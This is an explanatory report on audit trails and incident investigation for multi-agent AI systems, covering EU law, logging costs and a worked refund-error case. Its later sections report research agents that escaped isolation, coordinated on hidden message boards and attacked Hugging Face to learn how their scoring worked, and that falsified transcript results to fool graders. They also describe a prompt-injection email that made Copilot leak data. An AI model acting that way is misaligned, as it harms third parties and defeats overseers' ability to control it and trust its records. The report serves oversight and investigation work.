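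It is less certain whether destroying a key legally counts as erasure. The company can argue that nobody can read the message any more. A regulator could reply that the encrypted text still exists and that the company can't prove it destroyed every key. The rest of the entry still contains a customer number, a time and an amount, which the company may be able to link to a named person through its accounts. Deleting the message doesn't make the entry anonymous, so the company needs a separate legal reason to keep it. If a customer asks for erasure, the GDPR lets the company keep data that it needs for a legal obligation or a legal claim, but this may not cover every field.

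Hashes on a public ledger are the hardest case, because the company can never remove them. It should publish only a hash that covers many entries, never one for a single customer. That makes it very hard to connect the published value to a person, though it doesn't settle the legal question.

Deletion also gives a dishonest company an excuse for missing evidence. Each deletion should therefore leave an entry with the item's reference number, the date and the retention rule, but none of the deleted content. If a message was deleted after three weeks under a six-month rule, an auditor can ask why. When whole entries expire, the company can delete the oldest part of the chain and keep the hash of the last deleted entry as the new starting point. An outside witness who received that hash earlier can confirm that it is genuine.

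### What EU law requires

*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to technically allow automatic recording of events over their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after its release and during its use. For most of these systems, the article doesn't list which fields the logs must contain.

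Article 19 requires providers, the organisations that develop a system or market it under their own name, to keep the logs they control. The European Commission's *Article 26* similarly requires deployers, which use a system, to keep the automatically generated logs under their control. They must keep them for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise, "in particular in Union law on the protection of personal data".

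The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, expects smaller companies to have trouble proving that they comply with the EU AI Act. According to its article *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, some will lack a retention policy, but more often they will lack proof that the policy covers the AI system in question and that someone knows how to retrieve its logs.

There may also be disputes over which events a company must log. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that recording inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors isn't enough where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or missing oversight. That is a good reason to record approvals and handoffs, but Article 12 doesn't mention them as general requirements. Such records would also contain more information about employees, so limiting access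 to them would be more important.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) left Articles 12, 19 and 26 unchanged but postponed their application:

| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the safety laws listed in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

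A system in use before the rules take effect is exempt until its design changes significantly, but public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The provision gives no examples of a significant change, so a company that replaces an agent's language model twice a year can't be sure how long its exemption will last.

Police use of biometric identification has the most detailed record rules in these articles. Logs of remote biometric identification must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. When police search recorded material for a particular suspect, they generally need authorisation within 48 hours, either from a court or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to court review. If authorisation is refused, they must stop the search and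 delete the personal data linked to it. They must still document every use in the police file, so a record of the search remains after the personal data is deleted.

If EU financial services law governs a bank's internal processes, the bank keeps its AI logs with the other documents that this law requires, so the retention period depends on the financial rules.

### Agents outside the high-risk duties

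Articles 12, 19 and 26 will never apply to many company agents. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the uses in Annex III. An agent that summarises meetings or looks up orders is not normally used for any of these. Neither is the refund desk, which only decides whether to return money for a purchase.

In May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, and it describes the examples in them as not exhaustive. *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a summary by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, reports that the credit category excludes systems used only for customer service or for detecting financial fraud. Systems with a listed use can also be exempt if they don't materially influence the outcome of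 a decision.

The desk could still become high-risk if the company gave it more tasks. If the agents decided which customers may pay in instalments, they might be assessing credit. If an AI system used the audit trail to rate the employees who approve refunds, the employment category might apply. Dividing the work among several agents wouldn't avoid this, because the draft treats linked agents that together serve a high-risk purpose as one system.

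If the agent falls outside the AI Act's high-risk category, the company still has to follow the GDPR and its accounting rules. It also has practical reasons to keep an audit trail, since a customer may dispute a refund.

### How the Singapore Consensus divides the work

Articles 19 and 26 cover only logs under the organisation's control. In a system with several vendors, each organisation may control only some of the logs, so that nobody has them all. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank whose agents check new clients, with data spread across companies that don't share it.

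Bengio and colleagues divide the duties for auditability in three:

- *Developers of agents* build logging that covers inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, results and the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. They also build the views in which users can inspect an agent's actions.
- *Deployers* adapt the logging to their own use, protect the logs and make them tamper-evident, and set up alerts that help them respond to incidents.
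- *Whoever operates the orchestration layer*, which coordinates the agents, keeps the trail coherent across agents and organisations.

If the refund company built its agents and runs its own broker and gateway, it has all three duties. If it buys the payments agent from a vendor, the vendor has to make approvals and retries recordable. The company still has to switch on the recording, protect the records, and make refund numbers match across both systems.

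This division is non-binding guidance. It also works less well when two companies' agents deal with each other directly, because there may be no common orchestrator. The companies would have to agree by contract on shared reference numbers, retention periods and access to each other's logs. Bengio and colleagues also see regulators converging on trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. Article 12 clearly supports the point about automatic trails, but it doesn't mention tamper-evidence.

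### The cost of recording everything

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that logging every model call, reasoning step and tool call becomes impractically expensive. They give no prices, but a rough estimate for the refund desk is possible from these invented assumptions:

- The desk handles 300 cases a day.
- Each case produces six audit entries of 2 kilobytes.
- Each case needs 20 model calls, with 40 kilobytes of input and output per call.
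- The company keeps everything for one year in two copies.
- Storage costs 0.03 euros per gigabyte per month.

| What the desk keeps | New data per day | Stored after one year, both copies | Monthly cost after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit entries only | 3.6 MB | 2.6 GB | 0.08 euros |
| Audit entries and 10% of model calls | 27.6 MB | 20 GB | 0.60 euros |
| Audit entries and all model calls | 243.6 MB | 178 GB | 5.33 euros |

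Sampling would save this company less than 5 euros a month. A company a thousand times as large would save about 4,700 euros, which might be worth the trouble. Storage is only part of the cost, because software also has to index the records for searching and people have to examine the alerts. Srikumar and Nguyen report that checking a model's outputs with Anthropic's classifiers once added 23 per cent to computing costs. Anthropic reduced this to about 1 per cent by running a light check on everything and the expensive analysis only on suspicious cases. The refund desk can save on analysis in the same way and still record every payment.

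A sample is usually enough to measure performance. The desk makes 6,000 model calls a day. If 5 per cent of them fail, a random sample of 600 will usually give a failure rate between 3 and 7 per cent. An operator can use this estimate to see whether the system is getting worse, and it doesn't matter which calls are in the sample.

Sampling matters very much to the bookkeeper. If the desk sampled its audit entries at the same rate, the approval of the 350-euro refund would have a 90 per cent chance of being missing. If the software selected each entry separately, the chance of keeping all six entries for that refund would be one in a million. Selecting whole cases would avoid broken delegation chains, but nine out of ten cases would still leave no record. At the rate of one in 1,000 that Srikumar and Nguyen mention for network traffic, the desk would keep about one case every three days.

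Sampling also makes deletion harder to detect. A missing sequence number or an unmatched transfer needs an explanation when the trail is complete, but a sampled trail leaves out most entries anyway, so an insider who deletes one can blame the sampling. Keeping only the cases that look suspicious doesn't solve this, because a wrongful refund may look ordinary until the customer or the bank complains.

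Srikumar and Nguyen recommend more monitoring for high-stakes uses and less for others. The refund desk can apply this to individual actions. It keeps a full entry and the model's input for every payment. It also keeps a short entry for every order lookup, since even a harmless lookup exposes a customer's data to an agent. It keeps a 10 per cent sample of the remaining model calls for 30 days. At these prices, privacy is a better reason to sample than saving money, because the desk stores far fewer copies of what its customers wrote.

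## Reconstructing an incident and assigning responsibility

When an agent has done something wrong, good records can show what happened and often why. Who has to answer for it also depends on contracts, employees' roles and the law. An investigator should therefore establish the facts before discussing blame, in roughly this order:

1. Preserve the records.
2. Put all events on one time line.
3. Establish which agents, tools, permissions and channels existed at the time.
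4. Follow the delegation chain back from the action.
5. Compare records from independent sources.
6. Test the action against the rules then in force.
7. Separate the causes from the responsibility.

### A refund of 600 euros instead of 150

Suppose a customer buys four chairs for 150 euros each and returns one. The refund desk pays her 600 euros, the price of all four, after employee E-112 approves the payment. The bookkeeper notices the mistake 26 days later and investigates.

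She sees four possible causes. The agents' instructions may be wrong, or the approver may have been careless. The records agent looks up orders through a connector, so the outside supplier that wrote it or the company's database team that maintains it may also have made a mistake.

The desk deletes its detailed traces after 30 days, so the bookkeeper has four days left to save them. She suspends the deletion and has someone outside the four suspected groups copy the records and send a hash of the copy to the company's outside witness. She also needs the instructions, connector version, permissions and exact model version from the day of the refund. She asks the payment service and the supplier to keep their own records. All this should happen before anyone repairs the desk, since a repair may overwrite the evidence. If money is still leaving the company, an administrator should stop the agent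 first and write down what he changed.

### Reconstructing the events

The control service recorded the approval at 14:06:20, but the payment service recorded the payment request at 14:05:33, so the desk seems to have paid 47 seconds before anyone approved. The bookkeeper compares other payments from the same day and finds that the payment service recorded each one 50 seconds earlier than the gateway did. The control service shares the gateway's clock, so she adds 50 seconds to the request's time and gets 14:06:23, three seconds after the approval. She keeps the original times next to the corrected ones so that someone else can check her correction.

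Next she needs the map of agents as it was that afternoon. Today's map shows version 5.1 of the connector, but the registry's history shows that the database team installed version 5.0 the day before the refund and replaced it a week later. She also checks whether the wrong amount reached the payments agent indirectly. The log of the shared file store shows that the agent read nothing there that day, so the amount didn't come from a file.

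The delegation chain runs from the customer through the intake agent and the payments agent to the payment service. The chain is complete, but it only shows who asked whom to act. To find the mistake, the bookkeeper also has to trace the number 600. The records agent read it in a field called "refundable amount" and passed it to the intake agent, which passed it to the payments agent. The wrong number came through the records agent and the connector, neither of which is in the delegation chain.

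Three agents' records contain the figure 600 euros, but they don't confirm one another because each agent copied it from the same field. The customer's message, which is independent of that field, mentions one chair. The payment service's log independently confirms that 600 euros left the account.

The bookkeeper then tests the payment against the rules:

| Rule in force that day | Result |
|---|---|
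| A person must approve refunds above 200 euros | Compliance |
| No refund may exceed 1,000 euros | Compliance |
| A refund may not exceed the price of the returned goods | Violation |
| The approver must compare the amount with the customer's claim | Undecidable, because no record shows whether she did |

### Finding the causes

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) groups the possible causes of an incident into three kinds. *System factors* come from the agent's design, such as its training or standing instructions. *Contextual factors* come from its task, tools and information. *Cognitive errors* are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. The term describes the agent's behaviour and doesn't imply a human-like mind.

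One incident can have causes of all three kinds. At the refund desk, the intake agent's instructions were to use the connector's amount (system), the connector supplied the wrong amount (contextual), and the agent overlooked the words "one of the four chairs" (cognitive). None of the three kinds clearly covers an approver who works too fast. HFACS, an aviation scheme that Ezell and colleagues cite as a model, has levels for supervision and the organisation, and the company should add both.

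To find out which causes mattered, the bookkeeper can have the developers rerun the case in a test system with a dummy payment service. Rerunning an agent can't establish what it did the first time, but repeated runs can show how much a single change affects the result. Suppose they run each version 20 times:

| Version | Runs that requested 150 euros |
|---|---|
| Everything as it was | 1 of 20 |
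| Previous version of the connector | 20 of 20 |
| Connector 5.0, with an instruction to refund only returned items | 18 of 20 |

The connector's update to version 5.0 caused the error, since the older version gives the right amount every time. The supplier had changed "refundable amount" from the price of the returned item to the total of the order. But the update wasn't the only cause, because better instructions would have prevented most of the harm. The test requires the exact model version used on the day of the incident. If the provider has withdrawn it, the developers can only test a substitute, which may behave differently.

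### From causes to responsibility

The bookkeeper now has a causal chain with good evidence for every link. It still doesn't tell her who should bear the loss of 450 euros:

| Who | What the records show | What decides their responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the instructions | No check of the amount against the customer's message | Whether allowing for partial returns was part of the job |
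| Approver | Approval 12 seconds after opening the case | Her duties and training, and what her screen showed |
| Database team | Installed the update without a test | Whether this team or another had to test updates |
| Supplier | Changed the field's meaning and mentioned it in the release notes | What the contract requires for such changes |

The same log could leave either party responsible, depending on the contract. The supplier may owe the company the money if the contract requires 30 days' written notice of changes, but the company probably bears the loss itself if the contract lets the supplier change fields at any time and makes the customer responsible for testing.

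The legal answer may also differ by purpose. The company may be able to reclaim the overpayment from the customer. Employment law may protect the approver from having to pay for an honest mistake, even if her manager is right to criticise it. If the desk had instead overcharged the customer by 450 euros, she would have a claim against the company, whichever team had made the mistake.

Nian and colleagues want an audit's verdict to include "the responsible component or responsibility chain". A component can be responsible only in the sense that it caused the result. The payments agent can't sign a contract, lose its job or repay 450 euros. An investigator who ends her report with "the agent was responsible" has named a cause but left out the people who chose the agent, instructed it and gave it permission to pay.

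A company can settle much of the responsibility before an incident. For each agent, tool and rule, its registry can list who must test changes and who can stop it. The supplier's contract can specify what notice the supplier gives of changes, how long it keeps its records and whether an investigator may see them. Investigators can then use the log to check whether people did what they had agreed to do.

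### Blaming the last approver

A serious objection to detailed approval logs is that they can focus blame on the approver. The entry for the 600-euro refund identifies one person, E-112, as the approver, but not the people who wrote the instructions, chose the connector or designed the approval screen. A manager who wants a quick answer will find E-112 first. A company could even add an approval step mainly to have someone to blame, without giving that person the time or information to stop a bad payment.

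A log like that would mislead its readers, but the company can record the conditions of the approval as well as the click. If the control service had saved what E-112 saw and how much work she had, the bookkeeper would know that the screen showed the refund and the order total, both 600 euros, but not the customer's message. She would also know that E-112 had 240 cases to decide in an eight-hour shift, or two minutes for each. The amount looked correct on E-112's screen, and more care would probably not have helped unless she had opened the original message.

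The trail should also name the people who made earlier decisions, including releasing the instructions, installing the connector and setting the number of cases per shift. It should keep the approver's name, because removing it would make fraud by approvers harder to find. Colleagues might also still blame E-112 from memory, and she would have no evidence in her defence.

This reply only partly answers the objection. The company chooses what to record, and its managers may prefer to log employees' clicks rather than their own decisions about staffing. Recording how long each approval takes also puts employees under closer surveillance. The company should therefore agree with its employees on what it records and let approvers see and contest the entries about them.

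### The attack on Hugging Face

A much larger investigation followed an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a given software vulnerability. OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board they had set up in an internal service for software packages. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

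These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Both organisations published the findings under the same title in 2026, so Redwood Research's version isn't independent confirmation.

OpenAI's own technical report, published the same day, found that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories between 11 and 13 July.

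The incident happened in a research environment where OpenAI had switched off safeguards that it uses in its products, so that it could measure what the models could do without them. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent and never meant to release. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, agents were less than a hundredth as likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its products. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often a company's refund agents might compromise infrastructure. It is more useful as a test of whether investigators can reconstruct the actions of hundreds of agents.

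The test helped cause the attack. OpenAI's evaluations contain 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and some of those are probably impossible. The unsolved tasks are 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. Many agents with such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to learn how the automatic scoring worked.

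An investigator looking for a single chain of command would have missed most of this. One agent did coordinate others, and METR found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that led back to it. But among 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, METR's analysis found that only 25 were motivated by a direct assignment or division of labour, while 97 were motivated by getting information about the scoring or access to it. An AI model identified these motives, and METR didn't have time to check them closely. The assignments also carried no authority, because OpenAI had told each agent to use only the intended vulnerability and another agent's request couldn't change that.

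### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack began:

| Date in 2026 | What staff learned | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes none |
| 27 June | After an alert about network scanning, responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and found a message board | On-call staff advised that stopping the evaluation wasn't necessary |
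| 5 July | After an outage and another alert, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to the package service | OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July |

OpenAI acted on the July warning, but treated it mainly as a fault in one service. According to its report, the leaders of its incident response didn't recognise the board's existence or significance at that time, although responders had found a board in June. The information was in the company's records but hadn't reached the people who decided whether to restart the tests. Agents set up new boards on 8 July.

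Stopping the June evaluation might not have prevented the attack, which came from later runs. A wider review of why agents were communicating at all would have had a better chance of preventing it. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It also claims that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed this, and an incident is easier to detect when investigators already know what to look for.

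OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the attack until a week after it ended. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents. OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the break-in. The address of OpenAI's package service and the agents' outside storage account also appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. Neither company could have made this connection as reliably from its own records alone.

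### How investigators reconstructed the attack

METR worked mainly from two collections:

| Record | What it contributed | Gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the main message board | Messages, files and their times | Messages sent by other routes, and possible changes before OpenAI made the copy |
| About 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs | Actions, written reasoning, and which agents wrote or read a message | Lost parts, no times for individual actions, and some falsified results |

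The agents chose their own names on the board, so METR searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each message. To measure how complete its evidence was, it did the same for a random sample of 100 messages and found the exact action behind 93 and the likely agent behind another six. METR concludes that it had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of messages with a traceable action is about 86 to 97 per cent.

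This check had already changed the investigation. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR sampled 15 messages about the attack and could trace only three of them to transcripts in this set. OpenAI later estimated that the set contained roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. It then searched for every agent that had used the main board and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which METR already had. Without the check, METR might have described a minority of the attack as the whole.

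METR built a timeline by finding steps where an agent had seen the real time and estimating the times of the steps between them. If an agent saw 10:00 at step 40 and 10:10 at step 60, step 50 probably happened at about 10:05. The method assumes that every step takes equally long, so one slow step can make the estimates wrong. METR checked its estimates against 20 exact times from OpenAI and found that most of the estimates were quite accurate.

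The two reports agree closely on the main events. METR puts the discovery of working Hugging Face credentials at about 9:40 on 10 July, and OpenAI puts it at 9:41. But METR counts two credentials in that discovery, while OpenAI counts 14. METR also took some technical details from OpenAI's and Hugging Face's timelines, so the agreement is weaker evidence than if the two investigations had been independent.

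### Falsified transcripts

METR found falsified results in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it reviewed (about 7 per cent), where the transcript didn't correctly show what a command had done. Every case it found was a small and obvious test, and it found no case in which an agent had successfully rewritten earlier entries. The agents' written reasoning suggests that they were trying to deceive the automatic scoring, not human investigators.

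The true share is probably somewhat higher, because METR's search missed at least one known case. Subtle falsifications would also be harder to find than obvious ones, so the known cases may be small in scale partly because of how METR searched. METR says it can't rule out other cases.

OpenAI's report states that none of the observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. This seems to conflict with METR's finding of altered results in the transcripts OpenAI supplied. OpenAI may be referring to other logs or runs, but neither report explains the difference.

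Hashes and signatures wouldn't have exposed these falsifications, because the results were already false when they reached the transcript. An investigator needs a record kept by the system the agent acted on, such as the payment service's log at the refund desk.

### What outside investigators need

METR could investigate in such detail because OpenAI gave it far more access than most outsiders get. Ezell and colleagues describe EchoLeak, a vulnerability in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. A malicious email could make the assistant reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Public notices described the flaw but didn't include the information needed to explain why the model complied. It may have mistaken the email's hidden text for a user's request, or recognised the text as hostile and obeyed it anyway, and each failure would need a different repair.

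Ezell and colleagues recommend that investigators have access to three kinds of information:

- *Activity logs* of the inputs and outputs of every component, including the model's written reasoning.
- *System documentation and access*, including a log of changes and, for serious incidents, the model itself in the same version and surroundings.
- *Tool information*, such as each tool's version, permissions, errors and state before and after the incident.

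Some of this is too sensitive for a public report. Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies publish a redacted account, keep the complete records for an initial period, and extend that period if an investigation becomes necessary. Investigators could examine confidential material on the company's premises. Some AI providers let approved customers opt out of data storage altogether, and the researchers acknowledge that this may make a full investigation impossible. If the refund desk had such an agreement with its model provider, its own gateway might hold the only copy of the model's inputs.

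METR's access was close to these recommendations, but it still had important limits:

- Its three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises. They could request data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves.
- They couldn't run the research model behind most of the attack, so they couldn't test causes by repeating a run with one change.
- OpenAI set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. The earlier incidents in training and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems were out of scope.
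- OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, nothing removed was important to its conclusions.
- The transcripts were so long that AI agents did most of the analysis. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5 per cent of the attacking agents. METR caught several of their errors and can't exclude deliberate deception.

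METR took no payment, although it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. It also admits that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions, but an investigator who depends on an invitation has a reason to soften criticism. A legal right of access would reduce that pressure.

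The agreed scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation. METR can therefore explain how the agents came to attack Hugging Face, but it can't judge whether OpenAI's staff should have stopped them in June. The public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account for that. Flaws in another company's package software, credentials that users had left exposed, and vulnerabilities at Hugging Face also contributed to the incident. Neither report settles how contracts or courts should divide the responsibility.

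### When the logs are missing

METR could fill small gaps because most of the transcripts had survived, but sometimes an investigator has only the finished text. Suppose the refund desk's agents jointly write an email that promises a customer 600 euros, and someone copies it into another system that removes the agents' names. If the logs are gone too, the bookkeeper can't tell from ordinary text which agent made the promise.

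Nian and colleagues describe a method for this situation called implicit execution tracing, which comes from research with the same lead author. While an agent writes, the software uses a secret key for that agent to change the token probabilities slightly, which leaves a statistical pattern in the text. An auditor with the register of keys later moves a window along the text, scores it for each agent's pattern, and looks for the points where the best match changes.

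The researchers tested groups of four to six agents:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Tokens attributed to the right agent | 82–87% |
| Overlap between recovered and true segments | 81–84% |
| Similarity of the recovered order of segments to the true order | 91–95% |
| Attribution after the removal of all agent identifiers | 22–24% |
| Other methods after the same removal | 0–4% |

At the best rates, a 200-token email would still have about 27 to 36 tokens assigned to the wrong agent. That may be accurate enough to identify which agent wrote a long paragraph, but not which one wrote a single number.

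The result is much weaker without the identifiers. A random choice among four to six agents would be right 17 to 25 per cent of the time. The method did better than its competitors, which scored well below that range, so the measure may be stricter than a simple guess. But a method that is wrong more than three times out of four can't support an accusation. At most it could suggest where to look for other evidence.

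The method also doesn't recover which agents sent messages to which. It can suggest that the payments agent's sentence followed the intake agent's in the finished email, but not that the wrong amount came from the records agent, which may have written none of the text. It can't show whether anyone approved the payment or whether the money left the account. It works only if the company built the patterns into its agents before the incident.

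For the 600-euro refund, the bookkeeper would learn more from records that other people still hold. The payment service can confirm the transfer, the customer has her original message, and the supplier can show when it changed the connector. If E-112's approval was recorded only in the lost log, E-112's memory may be the only remaining evidence of it, and the bookkeeper should report that part as undecidable.
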